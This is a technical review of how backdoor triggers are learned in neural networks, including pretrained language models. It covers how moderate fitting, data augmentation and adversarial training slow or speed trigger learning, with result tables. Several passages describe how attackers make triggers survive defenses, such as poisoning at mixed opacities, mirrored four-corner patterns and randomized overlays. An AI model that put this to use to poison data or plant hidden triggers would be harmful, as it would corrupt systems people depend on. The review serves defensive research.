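Pretrained language models can learn the intended task before the backdoor trigger, which is the more favorable order for a defender. In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on poisoned text-classification data. They describe a first phase, moderate fitting, in which the model mostly learns the patterns shared by the clean examples, and a second phase, overfitting, in which it also learns the trigger. When they tracked a model during training, its accuracy on clean examples rose before the attack's success rate did.

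They tried to keep the model in the first phase by training for fewer epochs, lowering the learning rate, and reducing what they call the model's capacity. To reduce capacity, they froze the pretrained weights and trained a small set of added parameters, which a second small network generated from a short list of numbers. They shortened this list, called the bottleneck, to limit what the model could learn.

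The method worked very well against meaningless trigger words, such as "cf", inserted into movie reviews. In one setup, shrinking the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 cut attack success from 97.2% to 8.1%, close to the model's ordinary error rate. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 94.5% to 93.7%.

Other triggers were harder to suppress. The next table gives results on the same movie reviews for an inserted sentence and for text rewritten in the style of the Bible.

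| Limit | Inserted sentence: attack success | Inserted sentence: clean accuracy | Biblical style: attack success | Biblical style: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck of 32 | 100% | 94.6% | 86.0% | 94.7% |
| Bottleneck of 1 | 42.2% | 92.8% | 60.9% | 91.4% |
| 10 epochs | 99.9% | 94.9% | 86.2% | 94.2% |
| 1 epoch | 35.2% | 90.8% | 61.8% | 93.8% |
| Learning rate 0.00002 | 100% | 94.8% | 86.2% | 94.2% |
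| Learning rate 0.0000005 | 60.8% | 91.6% | 42.2% | 91.8% |

Moderate limits did little against the inserted-sentence trigger. Attack success was still 87% after two epochs of training and 98% with a bottleneck of 4, although that bottleneck had nearly eliminated the attack that used inserted words. A developer who doesn't know the trigger therefore cannot tell how tight the limit has to be. Some of the attack success that remained with the biblical-style trigger may be ordinary error, because rewriting a review can obscure its meaning even for a clean model.

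Poisoning more of the training data also weakened the protection. With a bottleneck of 1, raising the poisoning rate from 10% to 20% increased the success rate of a trigger based on sentence structure from 42% to 66%. When the task was sorting news articles by topic, fewer epochs and lower learning rates barely reduced this trigger's success rate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that rewriting news text to fit the trigger changes it so much that the model learns the trigger easily.

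Their results for images help explain the conflict with Li and colleagues. At a low learning rate, a network pretrained on ImageNet learned CIFAR-10 before it learned a patch trigger. They suggest that pretraining had already taught the network to extract ordinary features, which helped it learn the real task sooner. Training for only five epochs at the low rate sharply reduced attack success but also lowered accuracy somewhat. Limiting the learning rate or the number of epochs did not stop a trigger blended over the whole image.

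However, pretraining and a low learning rate do not guarantee protection. Truong and colleagues used both with their ResNet-50 networks, which still learned the backdoor, probably because training continued until accuracy leveled off. To stay in the first phase, a developer may have to stop training while the model is still improving.

### Capacity or speed?

The bottleneck experiments are weaker evidence about capacity than they appear. Even with a bottleneck of 1, the network that generates the added parameters has a separate trained weight for each one, so by the paper's formula it can still produce any set of values. With a narrow bottleneck, each value is the sum of fewer products, which changes how far one update moves it. The bottleneck may therefore work largely as a lower learning rate. Zhu and colleagues also found that two standard methods of training only a few added parameters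 gave poor protection without the bottleneck.

Freezing layers does more to limit what a network can learn. Abad and colleagues found that backdoors took hold better when they trained an image network from scratch or left many layers trainable. In one case they had to unfreeze several layers to make the attack more effective. But freezing relies on the pretrained weights being clean. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) warns that if an attacker has already planted a backdoor in them, updating only a few parameters may let it survive.

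All these limits can also suppress rare patterns that the developer wants the model to learn. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 movie reviews with 464 news articles and trained one model on both tasks. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 1 lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 92.2% on the reviews and from 95.4% to 71.2% on the news articles. Similarly, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10 and found that the settings that best resisted backdoors also made the network worse at recognizing cats. Average clean accuracy can hide this loss, since rare cases usually make up a small part of the test set.

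## Which data augmentations slow trigger learning, and which triggers survive them?

Data augmentation randomly alters each training image on every pass through the training set, for example by shifting or mirroring it. Developers use it because it improves accuracy on new images. It can also fade a trigger, cut it in half or remove it before the image reaches the network. Whether this slows the learning of a backdoor depends on how the augmentation changes the label, if at all, and on how much of the image the trigger covers.

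### From crops to CutMix

Random cropping and flipping are the most common augmentations. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels square, and a typical recipe adds a four-pixel border, crops a random 32 by 32 window and mirrors the result half the time. If a poisoned image has a 4 by 4 patch in its lower right corner, 25 of the 81 possible windows contain the whole patch (31%), 17 contain none of it (21%) and the rest contain part of it. Flipping then moves half of the intact patches to the left side, so the whole patch appears on its original side only about 15% of the time.

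This helps explain why crops and flips made Turner and colleagues' single-corner pattern almost useless. Their four-corner version uses mirrored copies, so a flip leaves the arrangement unchanged. At least one complete copy also survives every crop with these augmentation settings.

Other augmentations alter images more drastically. Cutout blanks out a box at a random position and keeps the label. Mixup blends two training images, A and B, and blends their labels in the same proportions:

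new image = r × A + (1 − r) × B

new label = r × label A + (1 − r) × label B

Here r is the share of the blend that comes from A. A label is a list of numbers, one for each class, so a label of 75% truck and 25% deer trains the network to divide its confidence in that ratio. Some versions of mixup blend four images instead of two.

CutMix pastes a box from one image onto another:

new image = M ⊙ A + (1 − M) ⊙ B

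The mask M is 0 inside the box, where the pixels come from B, and 1 everywhere else. ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The labels blend as in mixup, but r is now the share of the area that comes from A. The sides of the box are therefore √(1 − r) times the sides of the image. At r = 0.75, a 32 by 32 image receives a 16 by 16 box.

MaxUp makes several augmented copies of each image, using cutout or any other method, and trains on whichever copy has the highest loss:

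minimize the average over images of max(loss on copy 1, ..., loss on copy m)

### One patched truck

Suppose an attacker's target class is "truck", and the attacker adds the 4 by 4 patch to pictures that already show trucks. The training program then combines one of these pictures with a clean picture of a deer. The table gives some possible results.

| Method | Truck's share | Patch in the new image | New label |
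|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 75% | 75% strength | 75% truck |
| Mixup | 25% | 25% strength | 25% truck |
| CutMix, pasted deer misses the patch | 75% | Full strength | 75% truck |
| CutMix, pasted deer covers the patch | 75% | Absent | 75% truck |
| CutMix, pasted piece of truck includes the patch | 25% | Full strength | 25% truck |
| CutMix, pasted piece of truck lacks the patch | 25% | Absent | 25% truck |

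Mixup fades the patch by the same proportion as the label. If every truck in the training set has the patch, the network can predict the truck's share of the label from the patch's strength alone, with little need to learn what a truck looks like. At test time the patch appears at full strength, so a network that has learned this rule predicts "truck" with full confidence.

CutMix often separates the patch from the label. Some of the new images show most of a truck without the patch, and others show the patch with only a small piece of truck. If the truck image's share of the new image is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the patch's chance of surviving equals that share, the patch survives half the time. The label then averages two-thirds truck when the patch is present and one-third when it is absent. The patch therefore predicts the label only roughly, while the visible area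 of truck always matches it, so recognizing trucks reduces the loss more than recognizing the patch does.

### Patches on CIFAR-10

Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, ran this comparison with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They put a random 4 by 4 patch on either 10% or all of the training images in a target class. They then added the patch to test images from a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the target class. They averaged the results over 20 runs with different pairs of classes.

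| Training | Attack success, 10% of class patched | Clean accuracy, 10% patched | Attack success, whole class patched | Clean accuracy, whole class patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 45.6% | 94.3% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Mixup | 23.9% | 94.4% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| CutMix | 7.0% | 95.1% | 14.1% | 94.2% |

Mixup gave no protection when the whole class was patched, as expected from the truck example. It helped when only a tenth of the class had the patch. In that case most trucks in the blends have no patch, so the network still has to learn what trucks look like. CutMix worked in both cases. Two defenses that try to find and remove poisoned images did worse in the 10% case, leaving attack success at 44% or more and reducing clean accuracy.

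When the whole class is patched, CutMix raises clean accuracy by nine points over the poisoned network trained without it, because it prevents damage caused by the attack. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020), a shorter early version of the work, presents a gain of this size as a benefit of the method. The network trained without CutMix had learned to identify the target class by the patch, which ordinary test images don't have. A network that normally scores 94.3% but misses every image in one of ten equal classes would score about 84.9%, almost exactly the 85.0% in the table. In the 10% case, the attack did little damage to clean accuracy, and CutMix improved it by less than a point. That case is also more realistic, because a developer would probably notice a class that the network almost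 never recognizes.

The size of the protection is less certain than its direction. In the 2020 version, which averages only four runs, Borgnia and colleagues report a weaker effect:

| Training | Attack success, 10% of class patched | Clean accuracy, 10% patched | Attack success, whole class patched | Clean accuracy, whole class patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 57% | 94% | 100% | 85% |
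| Mixup | 42% | 95% | 100% | 85% |
| CutMix | 23% | 95% | 36% | 94% |

The ranking is the same in the earlier version, but attack success after CutMix is two to three times as high as in the later experiments. The earlier version also describes mixup with randomly drawn proportions, while the later one specifies equal parts, which may explain some of the difference in the mixup results.

The 2021 version also tests two attacks that need more preparation. In the hidden-trigger attack, the training images contain no visible patch, but the attacker alters their pixels slightly so that the network processes them much as it would images with the patch. The clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues makes the poisoned images harder to recognize. Mixup reduced the success of the hidden-trigger attack from 60% to 20%, and CutMix reduced it to 10%. The success of the clean-label attack fell from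 65% to 25% with mixup and 15% with CutMix. These figures are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that each of the 20 runs counted as a single success or failure. If so, mixup and CutMix differ by only two runs for each attack. The paper gives no clean accuracy for these tests.

In all of these attacks, the poisoned images have correct labels. With false labels, the patch would be the best available clue to the label. CutMix would still remove the patch from many poisoned images, which should weaken the association between patch and label, but the network would have no easier way to predict the label than by using the patch. The low success rates under CutMix may therefore not carry over to mislabeled poison.

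### Attackers who know the augmentation

Borgnia and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, but only for targeted poisoning without a trigger, where the attacker wants the network to misclassify one particular test image. The attacker uses a method called Witches' Brew to make faint changes to 1% of the training images. The changes cover each image and are chosen so that training on them pushes the network toward the desired mistake. The adaptive version computes the changes on a network trained with the same augmentation as the victim's.

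These success rates come from the 2021 version. The clean accuracies and the row without extra augmentation, where training used only random crops and flips, come from the 2020 version.

| Extra augmentation | Success, ordinary attacker | Success, adaptive attacker | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.3% | 91.6% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Two-way mixup | 45% | 72.7% | 91.5% |
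| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5.3% | 20% | 86.1% |

Four-way mixup stopped nearly all attacks that didn't account for it, but more than half succeeded once the attacker adapted to it. MaxUp lost much less of its protection against adaptive attacks. Both methods lowered clean accuracy by about five or six points, so the early paper's claim of no accuracy tradeoff holds only for the milder augmentations, against which adaptive attacks succeeded at least 60% of the time.

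The smaller differences in the table may be noise. Each run ends in a single success or failure, and some percentages cannot come from exactly 20 runs (72.7%, for example, matches 8 successes in 11). The attack's success rate against CutMix fell from 75% to 60% when the attacker was better informed, which could easily be chance. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix is hard to plan for because the attacker cannot know where the box will fall. That could explain why adapting didn't help the attacker, but not why it would make the attack less successful.

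These results show how misleading a test against an unsuspecting attacker can be, but they don't include success rates for an adaptive attacker who uses a trigger. One obvious response to CutMix would be to use several copies of a patch, as in the four-corner pattern, since a single box is unlikely to cover them all.

### Training without labels

The best evidence on larger images comes from self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on unlabeled images. In a common form, the network learns to produce similar internal representations for two altered versions of the same image. A developer then trains a simple classifier on those representations using a small set of labeled images. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a patch to unlabeled images of one category, so that the network learns to represent any image with the patch as a member of that category.

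Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) tested i-CutMix, a version of CutMix for unlabeled images, in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*. They used ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 training images in 100 categories, with a patch covering about 5% of each poisoned image. The networks were ResNet-18 and ViT-B, a vision transformer, which divides an image into square tiles and processes the relations among them. The self-supervised training methods were MoCo and BYOL. The researchers trained the classifiers on clean labeled images and averaged the results over ten combinations of target category and trigger.

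| Network and method | Poisoning rate | Attack success without i-CutMix | Attack success with i-CutMix | Clean accuracy without i-CutMix | Clean accuracy with i-CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3 | 0.5% | 34.5% | 4.9% | 70.6% | 75.6% |
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3 | 1.0% | 51.2% | 8.8% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-18, MoCo-v2 | 0.5% | 14.2% | 2.5% | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-18, BYOL | 0.5% | 42.0% | 7.4% | 66.5% | 67.0% |

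In every setting, i-CutMix cut attack success to about a sixth of its former level or less. It also improved clean accuracy, even without poisoned data, raising ViT-B from 70.5% to 75.6%. A developer using MoCo would therefore have good reason to adopt it without considering backdoors, which makes its protection a clear case of incidental resistance. But i-CutMix doesn't remove the backdoor. The remaining attack success rate is still several times that of networks trained on clean data, which assigned patched images to the target category less than 1% of the time.

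Tejankar and colleagues then took i-CutMix apart, using ViT-B with Rottweilers as the target. They report the number of patched images wrongly classified as Rottweilers, out of a possible 4,950. As percentages, the results are:

| Change to each training image | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| Paste a piece of another image and blend the labels (i-CutMix) | 5.4% | 75.6% |
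| Paste a piece of another image, no label blending | 2.1% | 71.4% |
| Paste a black box (cutout) | 26.9% | 71.5% |
| Paste random noise | 29.9% | 70.5% |

A black box gave almost no protection, even though it hides the trigger as often as a piece of another image would, so hiding the trigger some of the time is not enough. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) describes CutMix as both removing some of an image's features and mixing in features from another image. In this experiment, nearly all the protection came from the mixing.

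Tejankar and colleagues believe that pasting pieces of other pictures into an image, as i-CutMix does, forces the network to use the whole image instead of relying on a small region. To check, they measured how strongly small regions could change the way networks trained on clean data grouped an image. i-CutMix reduced the total effect of these regions by 71% in ResNet-18 and 45% in ViT-B.

Pasting may also weaken the backdoor more directly. A pasted piece sometimes carries the trigger onto a picture of something else, which a black box never does. Without label blending, the network learns to label that picture as if the trigger were not there. This would explain why attack success was lowest in that row. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) uses this principle as a defense, spreading suspected trigger patterns over images of every class so that they no longer predict a particular class.

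*Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023) repeated the i-CutMix test on ViT-B with the same dataset and target, and also found that i-CutMix lowered attack success considerably. However, the undefended network assigned 63.9% of patched images to the Rottweiler category at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, more than twice the share Tejankar and colleagues found with a very similar setup. Differences of a few points between augmentations on a single target category may therefore mean little.

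Neither study tested i-CutMix against a trigger designed to withstand it. Tejankar and colleagues tried an attack that pastes the patch five times, covering about a quarter of the image, but only to test a method for removing poisoned images. Against an undefended ViT-B, the attack succeeded about 40% of the time with five patches and 34.5% with one.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

CutMix is much less effective against a trigger that covers the whole image, such as a faint pattern laid over every pixel. If a quarter of a new image comes from a poisoned picture, the overlay covers a quarter of the image and the target class gets a quarter of the label. The extent of the overlay therefore matches the label, just as the strength of a patch does under mixup. Cutout leaves the overlay intact everywhere outside the masked box.

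Few studies test this prediction directly, but the Witches' Brew results are consistent with it. That attack also changes the whole image, and CutMix was the weakest of the extra augmentations against an ordinary attacker, although it had been the strongest against patches. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), which fine-tuned backdoored networks with mixup and cutout, also concludes that augmentation helps only against triggers that resemble the changes the augmentation makes.

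Some overlays are more fragile than this reasoning suggests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* that barely visible triggers designed for ordinary supervised training work less well in self-supervised training. Self-supervised methods usually apply heavy cropping, blurring and color changes, which may disturb a faint pattern more than a solid patch. Qian and colleagues describe an attack designed to resist augmentation, using a trigger that alters the image's frequencies (its fine and coarse patterns of variation).

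Some developers enlarge a training set by having a generative model make new images from the originals, and these images may not reproduce the trigger. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) finds that this augmentation weakens most clean-label attacks on average, one of them by 14.84%. An attack designed for generative augmentation almost always succeeded on versions of CIFAR-10 and the face dataset CelebA, but succeeded 39.91% of the time on a dataset with 196 kinds of car.

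### Triggers that become easier to recognize

When a trigger survives augmentation, the network trains on many forms of it, which can make the backdoor more general. Experiments in which the attacker varies the trigger directly support this.

In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the trigger separately in training and testing. In one experiment, they trained a small network on handwritten digits with a trigger patch at 20% opacity. The backdoor worked 98% of the time with a fully opaque test patch and 64% of the time with one at 10% opacity. When the training patch had 50% opacity, a test patch at 10% worked no more often than chance. Training on a faint trigger usually makes a network respond to stronger ones too, but a network trained on a strong trigger often misses a faint one.

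This helps explain why halving the strength of a patch, as equal-parts mixup does, may not protect a network. The patch is stronger at test time than in training, which favors the attacker.

Lin and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a mixture of opaque triggers and triggers at 10% opacity. They measured each attack's success at the test opacity where it did worst. On this measure, the best attack with a single training opacity scored 10.61%, about chance, and the mixture scored 92.77%. An attacker who expects an augmentation to fade the trigger could therefore prepare by poisoning at more than one opacity. Mixup with random proportions also shows the network a trigger at many strengths, but the effect may be weaker because mixup fades the label too, while these attacks kept the target label in full.

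Changes of position can have a similar effect. *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) studied distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". The attacker publishes a teacher with a backdoor, and a developer uses it to train a student on clean images. Wang and Zhao planted the backdoor with a faint pattern over the whole image, randomly flipping and cropping the pattern before adding it. On 50 classes of ImageNet, the trigger worked on the student for 72.61% of test images, compared with 27.62% without the random flips and crops.

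The teacher's own attack success hardly changed, at 99.78% with the flips and crops and 99.23% without them. Wang and Zhao suggest that this variation keeps the teacher from memorizing one exact arrangement of pixels and leads it to learn a broader association that also affects its outputs on clean images.

These attackers controlled the teacher's training and moved the trigger independently of the picture. A developer's crops and flips move both together, so ordinary augmentation may not broaden a backdoor as much. However, the four-corner attack of Turner and colleagues also worked better with crops and flips than without them. Augmentation can therefore weaken a trigger if it hides it, but strengthen one that it only moves. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) showed that a tampered augmentation routine can even plant a backdoor by itself.

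### Vision transformers and text

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks such as ResNet-18. The i-CutMix experiments are the clearest direct test on vision transformers, and they cover only self-supervised training. Recent work suggests that a trigger's position may matter less in vision transformers. *PASTA* (2026) finds that a trigger learned on one tile of the image also works on neighboring tiles, unlike in convolutional networks. A random crop that shifts the trigger by a tile may then do little to disguise it. This transfer between tiles is limited for inconspicuous triggers, and the paper's attack strengthens it by training with the trigger in several places.

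Two other studies suggest that vision transformers may not behave like convolutional networks, although neither varied augmentation. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that existing defenses perform significantly worse on transformers. But *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports that a patch attack at a 1% poisoning rate failed in two small vision transformers, and its experiments used 10% instead. Those networks were pretrained on clean images, so their apparent resistance may come from the pretraining rather than the architecture.

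For language models, the available evidence concerns augmentation by the attacker. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests an attacker who controls training and joins the response the backdoor should produce to some other response. This simple change substantially affected attack success and the performance of defenses. There appears to be no matching test of augmentation by a developer, such as paraphrasing the training texts or replacing words with synonyms. Paraphrasing would probably delete some inserted trigger phrases, much as cutout hides some patches. But in the ViT-B experiment, hiding the patch behind a black box barely reduced attack success, so deleting a phrase from some of the poisoned texts may not reduce it much either.

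## Does adversarial training make triggers easier or harder to learn?

In adversarial training, developers train the network on images with small changes chosen to increase its loss as much as possible, rather than the random changes used in data augmentation. The aim is to protect the finished network against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake.

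Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes to its input, but this doesn't always protect it from small triggers. The training can nearly eliminate a backdoor or make one much easier to plant, depending on which changes it allows, what the trigger looks like and whether the poisoned images have correct labels.

### The worst allowed change

Adversarial training chooses the weights w that solve

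min over w of Σᵢ [ max over x′ in B(xᵢ) of loss(w; x′, yᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label, and B(xᵢ) is the set of altered versions that the developer allows. For each batch, the training program holds the weights fixed and searches for the x′ with the highest loss. The search usually changes the pixels in several small steps, each in a direction that raises the loss, and moves the image back into B(xᵢ) if a step takes it outside. The program then updates the weights using the altered images and their original labels. Poisoned images go through the same search as clean ones.

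The most common version of adversarial training, L∞, limits how much each pixel can change. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, and a typical limit for CIFAR-10 is 8 levels. Another version, L2, limits the combined size of all the changes. Spatial adversarial training bends the image by moving pixels slightly instead of recoloring them.

### Evidence that it helps the attacker

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, compared ordinary and L∞ adversarial training on three datasets. The trigger was a patch in the lower right corner, 3×3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21×21 on ImageNet. They added it to half the images of the target class without changing the labels. The altered images made up 5% of the training set on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but about 0.05% on ImageNet.

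| Dataset | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, adversarial | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 55.5% |

Adversarially trained networks make more ordinary mistakes, but too few to explain the increase. On CIFAR-10, an error rate of 20.7% spread evenly over the nine wrong classes would put only about 2% of images in the target class.

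The attack also required fewer poisoned images under adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 88.9% of the time with 500 patched images under adversarial training, compared with 64.1% with 2,500 under ordinary training. Adversarial training also raised the success rate of a single-pixel trigger from 31.1% to 69.8%. Weng and colleagues found effects in the same direction with L2 adversarial training, a faster one-step search and networks with twice as many filters per layer.

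### Why a bold patch gains an advantage

Weng and colleagues explain the result in terms of robust features, which are patterns that still predict the label after small changes to the image. Ordinary networks also use fragile features, such as faint textures, which predict the label well but which small changes can disrupt. Adversarial training makes fragile features unreliable, so the network depends more on robust ones, such as a bold trigger patch.

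Suppose a faint texture typical of trucks shifts pixels by 5 levels. If the adversarial search can change each pixel by up to 8 levels, it can erase the texture or even reverse it. A black-and-white checkerboard alternates between 0 and 255, and the same search can bring those values only to 8 and 247, which leaves about 94% of the contrast.

Adversarial training makes every training image harder to recognize, so the patch becomes more useful for predicting the label. Turner and colleagues also made their correctly labeled poisoned images harder to recognize, with the same effect. Adversarial training should matter less when the poisoned images are mislabeled, because the patch is already the best clue to the label. Weng and colleagues did find similar attack success rates with and without it in that case.

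The direct evidence for this mechanism is thin. It consists mainly of maps showing which pixels most affected the predictions of two ImageNet networks, and a NeurIPS reviewer (2020) objected that it rested on a single example. Some other results also complicate the explanation. On CIFAR-10, adding layers designed to filter noise from the network's internal signals raised attack success from 64.1% to 99.6% without any adversarial training. That network had no measurable resistance to adversarial examples, so something other than robustness must have made the patch more effective.

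The researchers also penalized sharp changes in the loss when the input changes. As they strengthened this penalty, attack success on CIFAR-10 rose from 45% to 99%. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* proves that such a penalty weakens backdoors, but only for kernel regression, whose features are fixed.

The NeurIPS meta-review proposed that robust networks learn triggers on correctly labeled images more easily because these networks use different features. The experiments support this narrower claim much better than the claim of a general trade-off.

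### Matching the allowed changes to the trigger

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that the earlier result depended on the kind and size of perturbation used in training. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of trigger, including a 3 by 3 checkerboard on correctly labeled images at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

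For this patch, L∞ adversarial training raised attack success at budgets up to 12 levels, as Weng and colleagues had found. At 12 levels, the attack succeeded every time and clean accuracy was about 80%. Raising the budget to 16 levels cut attack success to nearly zero but lowered clean accuracy to about 70%. Spatial adversarial training with a small budget also nearly eliminated the backdoor and kept clean accuracy at about 85%.

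The pattern reversed when the trigger was a faint cartoon laid over the whole image. L∞ training with a budget of only 4 levels cut attack success from 98.5% to 4.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 87.2%. Spatial training did little against this trigger. Both methods stopped a third kind of trigger, a slight warping of the whole image.

Gao and colleagues suggest that small shifts distort a patch so badly that the network cannot learn it. That is plausible for a checkerboard, whose pattern changes from one pixel to the next. A solid square might be distorted less, since moving its pixels slightly would alter only its edges, but Gao and colleagues do not describe testing one.

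The overlay result fits the robust-feature explanation. At 10% opacity, an overlay can change a pixel by at most about 25 levels and usually changes it much less, so a budget of 4 can cancel much of the change.

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) tested a trigger that fits within the perturbation budget. They put a faint X in the corner of MNIST digits, gave those images false labels and made them 5% to 30% of the training set. Models trained the ordinary way learned the backdoor perfectly at every poisoning rate. L∞ adversarial training kept attack success between 0% and 5%, but raised the error on clean test digits from 1% or 2% to between 3% and 6%.

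Here the inner search can erase the X from a poisoned image or draw it on a clean one. If it draws an X on a seven, the label remains "seven", so the X no longer predicts the attacker's label. Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this under idealized assumptions, including enough data and a perfect inner search. If the allowed changes include the trigger, training either produces a network that resists it or leaves a high loss on the altered training images, which the developer can use to detect the problem.

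The warning was weak at low poisoning rates. The network misclassified 9% of the altered training images with no poisoning, 13% at a poisoning rate of 5%, and 41% at a rate of 30%.

### Searching or sampling

The inner search takes a lot of computation because each step requires another pass through the network, so Gao and colleagues tested whether random changes would work as well. The search was clearly worth the extra computation in these tests. With random noise that reduced clean accuracy to 86.9%, about the same as L∞ training, the overlay attack still succeeded 56.9% of the time. For the checkerboard, random shifts that reduced accuracy about as much as spatial training left attack success at 45.0%, compared with 3.0% for spatial training.

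Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, found the opposite when the allowed change was a patch pasted onto the image. Their attacker put a 4 by 4 trigger, either a noisy checkerboard or a small logo, on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images.

| Training | Attack success, checkerboard | Attack success, logo | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.9% | 79.7% | 17 minutes |
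| Paste patches optimized to do harm | 62.7% | 79.9% | 6 hours |
| Paste pieces of other images | 25.8% | 25.6% | 17 minutes |

Clean accuracy was between 91% and 92% in every case. The last method is equivalent to CutMix. Geiping and colleagues note that the worst patch is hard to find by optimization. Even a successful search might keep producing patches that look nothing like the attacker's, whereas pieces of real images are at least varied. A worst-case search therefore seems to help when small adjustments can reach the trigger, and much less when it must find the trigger from scratch.

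### Do the two papers contradict each other?

Gao and colleagues reproduced the central finding of Weng and colleagues, that L∞ training with a moderate budget makes a bold patch on correctly labeled images easier to learn. They then added conditions that reverse it, so the two studies mostly do not conflict. Adversarial training succeeded as a defense when it used spatial changes against patches or L∞ changes against faint overlays.

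The two groups do disagree about large L∞ budgets. Gao and colleagues call the earlier findings incomplete for ignoring the budget, but Weng and colleagues had varied it in their supplement. At a budget of 16 levels on CIFAR-10, Weng and colleagues found that the patch attack still succeeded every time, with clean accuracy down to 62.8%. Gao and colleagues measured a success rate near zero at the same budget. The most likely reason is that Weng and colleagues poisoned ten times as many images, although the two groups also used different networks. Testing both amounts of poisoning on one network would show whether this explains the difference.

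In *Exposing Backdoors in Robust Machine Learning Models*, Soremekun, Udeshi and colleagues (2020) used L2 adversarial training on data that included mislabeled images containing a patch, at a poisoning rate of 1%. A single-square trigger succeeded on 82.6% of CIFAR-10 test images and a two-square trigger on 99.9%. Success on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was at least 96%. They report no matching networks with ordinary training, so the results show that L2 training failed to prevent the backdoor, but not whether it made the trigger easier to learn.

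In a 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues extended their tests to patch attacks with false labels. Spatial training with a larger budget worked against these attacks at most poisoning rates but failed at 10%. Mixup and CutMix weakened patch attacks with correct labels but gave poor protection against those with false labels. Overall, spatial training worked against patches and L∞ or L2 training worked against overlays, a pattern that also held on CIFAR-100 and ten classes of ImageNet.

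*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched for unplanted triggers in ImageNet networks trained with L2 adversarial training. Small perturbation budgets gave little protection, and triggers still worked more than 70% of the time. Larger budgets helped unevenly. One search method's trigger succeeded only 20% of the time at a budget of 1, but another method found a trigger that succeeded 60% of the time at a budget of 3. The networks had never seen these triggers in poisoned data, so the results concern flaws in the finished networks more than how networks learn triggers. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites several later empirical studies of the trade-off for planted backdoors.

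### Combining the two kinds of change

A developer who does not know the trigger cannot choose the matching kind of adversarial training. Gao and colleagues therefore combined spatial changes with L∞ changes of up to 2 levels. The 2022 version gives these attack success rates:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, combined | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 checkerboard | 100% | 2.6% | 99.7% | 1.6% |
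| Four-corner pattern, correct labels | 88.6% | 0.2% | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Cartoon overlay | 98.5% | 3.7% | 94.5% | 6.7% |
| Random overlay | 100% | 5.5% | 99.9% | 22.9% |
| Slight warping | 95.0% | 1.8% | 96.0% | 5.9% |

The combined method lowered average attack success on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 2.4% across all the attacks tested. With Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defense that tries to isolate and unlearn poisoned examples, attack success averaged 61.2%. The combined method also lowered average clean accuracy, from 94.4% to 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.9% to 56.2% on CIFAR-100.

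Few developers would accept such losses to guard against a possible backdoor. The journal version recovers one or two points of clean accuracy by mixing a little random change into the adversarial change. For a developer who already uses L∞ training, the additional loss of accuracy may be small, since that training alone left Weng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 79.3% clean accuracy. But the combined method's smaller L∞ budget would probably protect less against adversarial examples.

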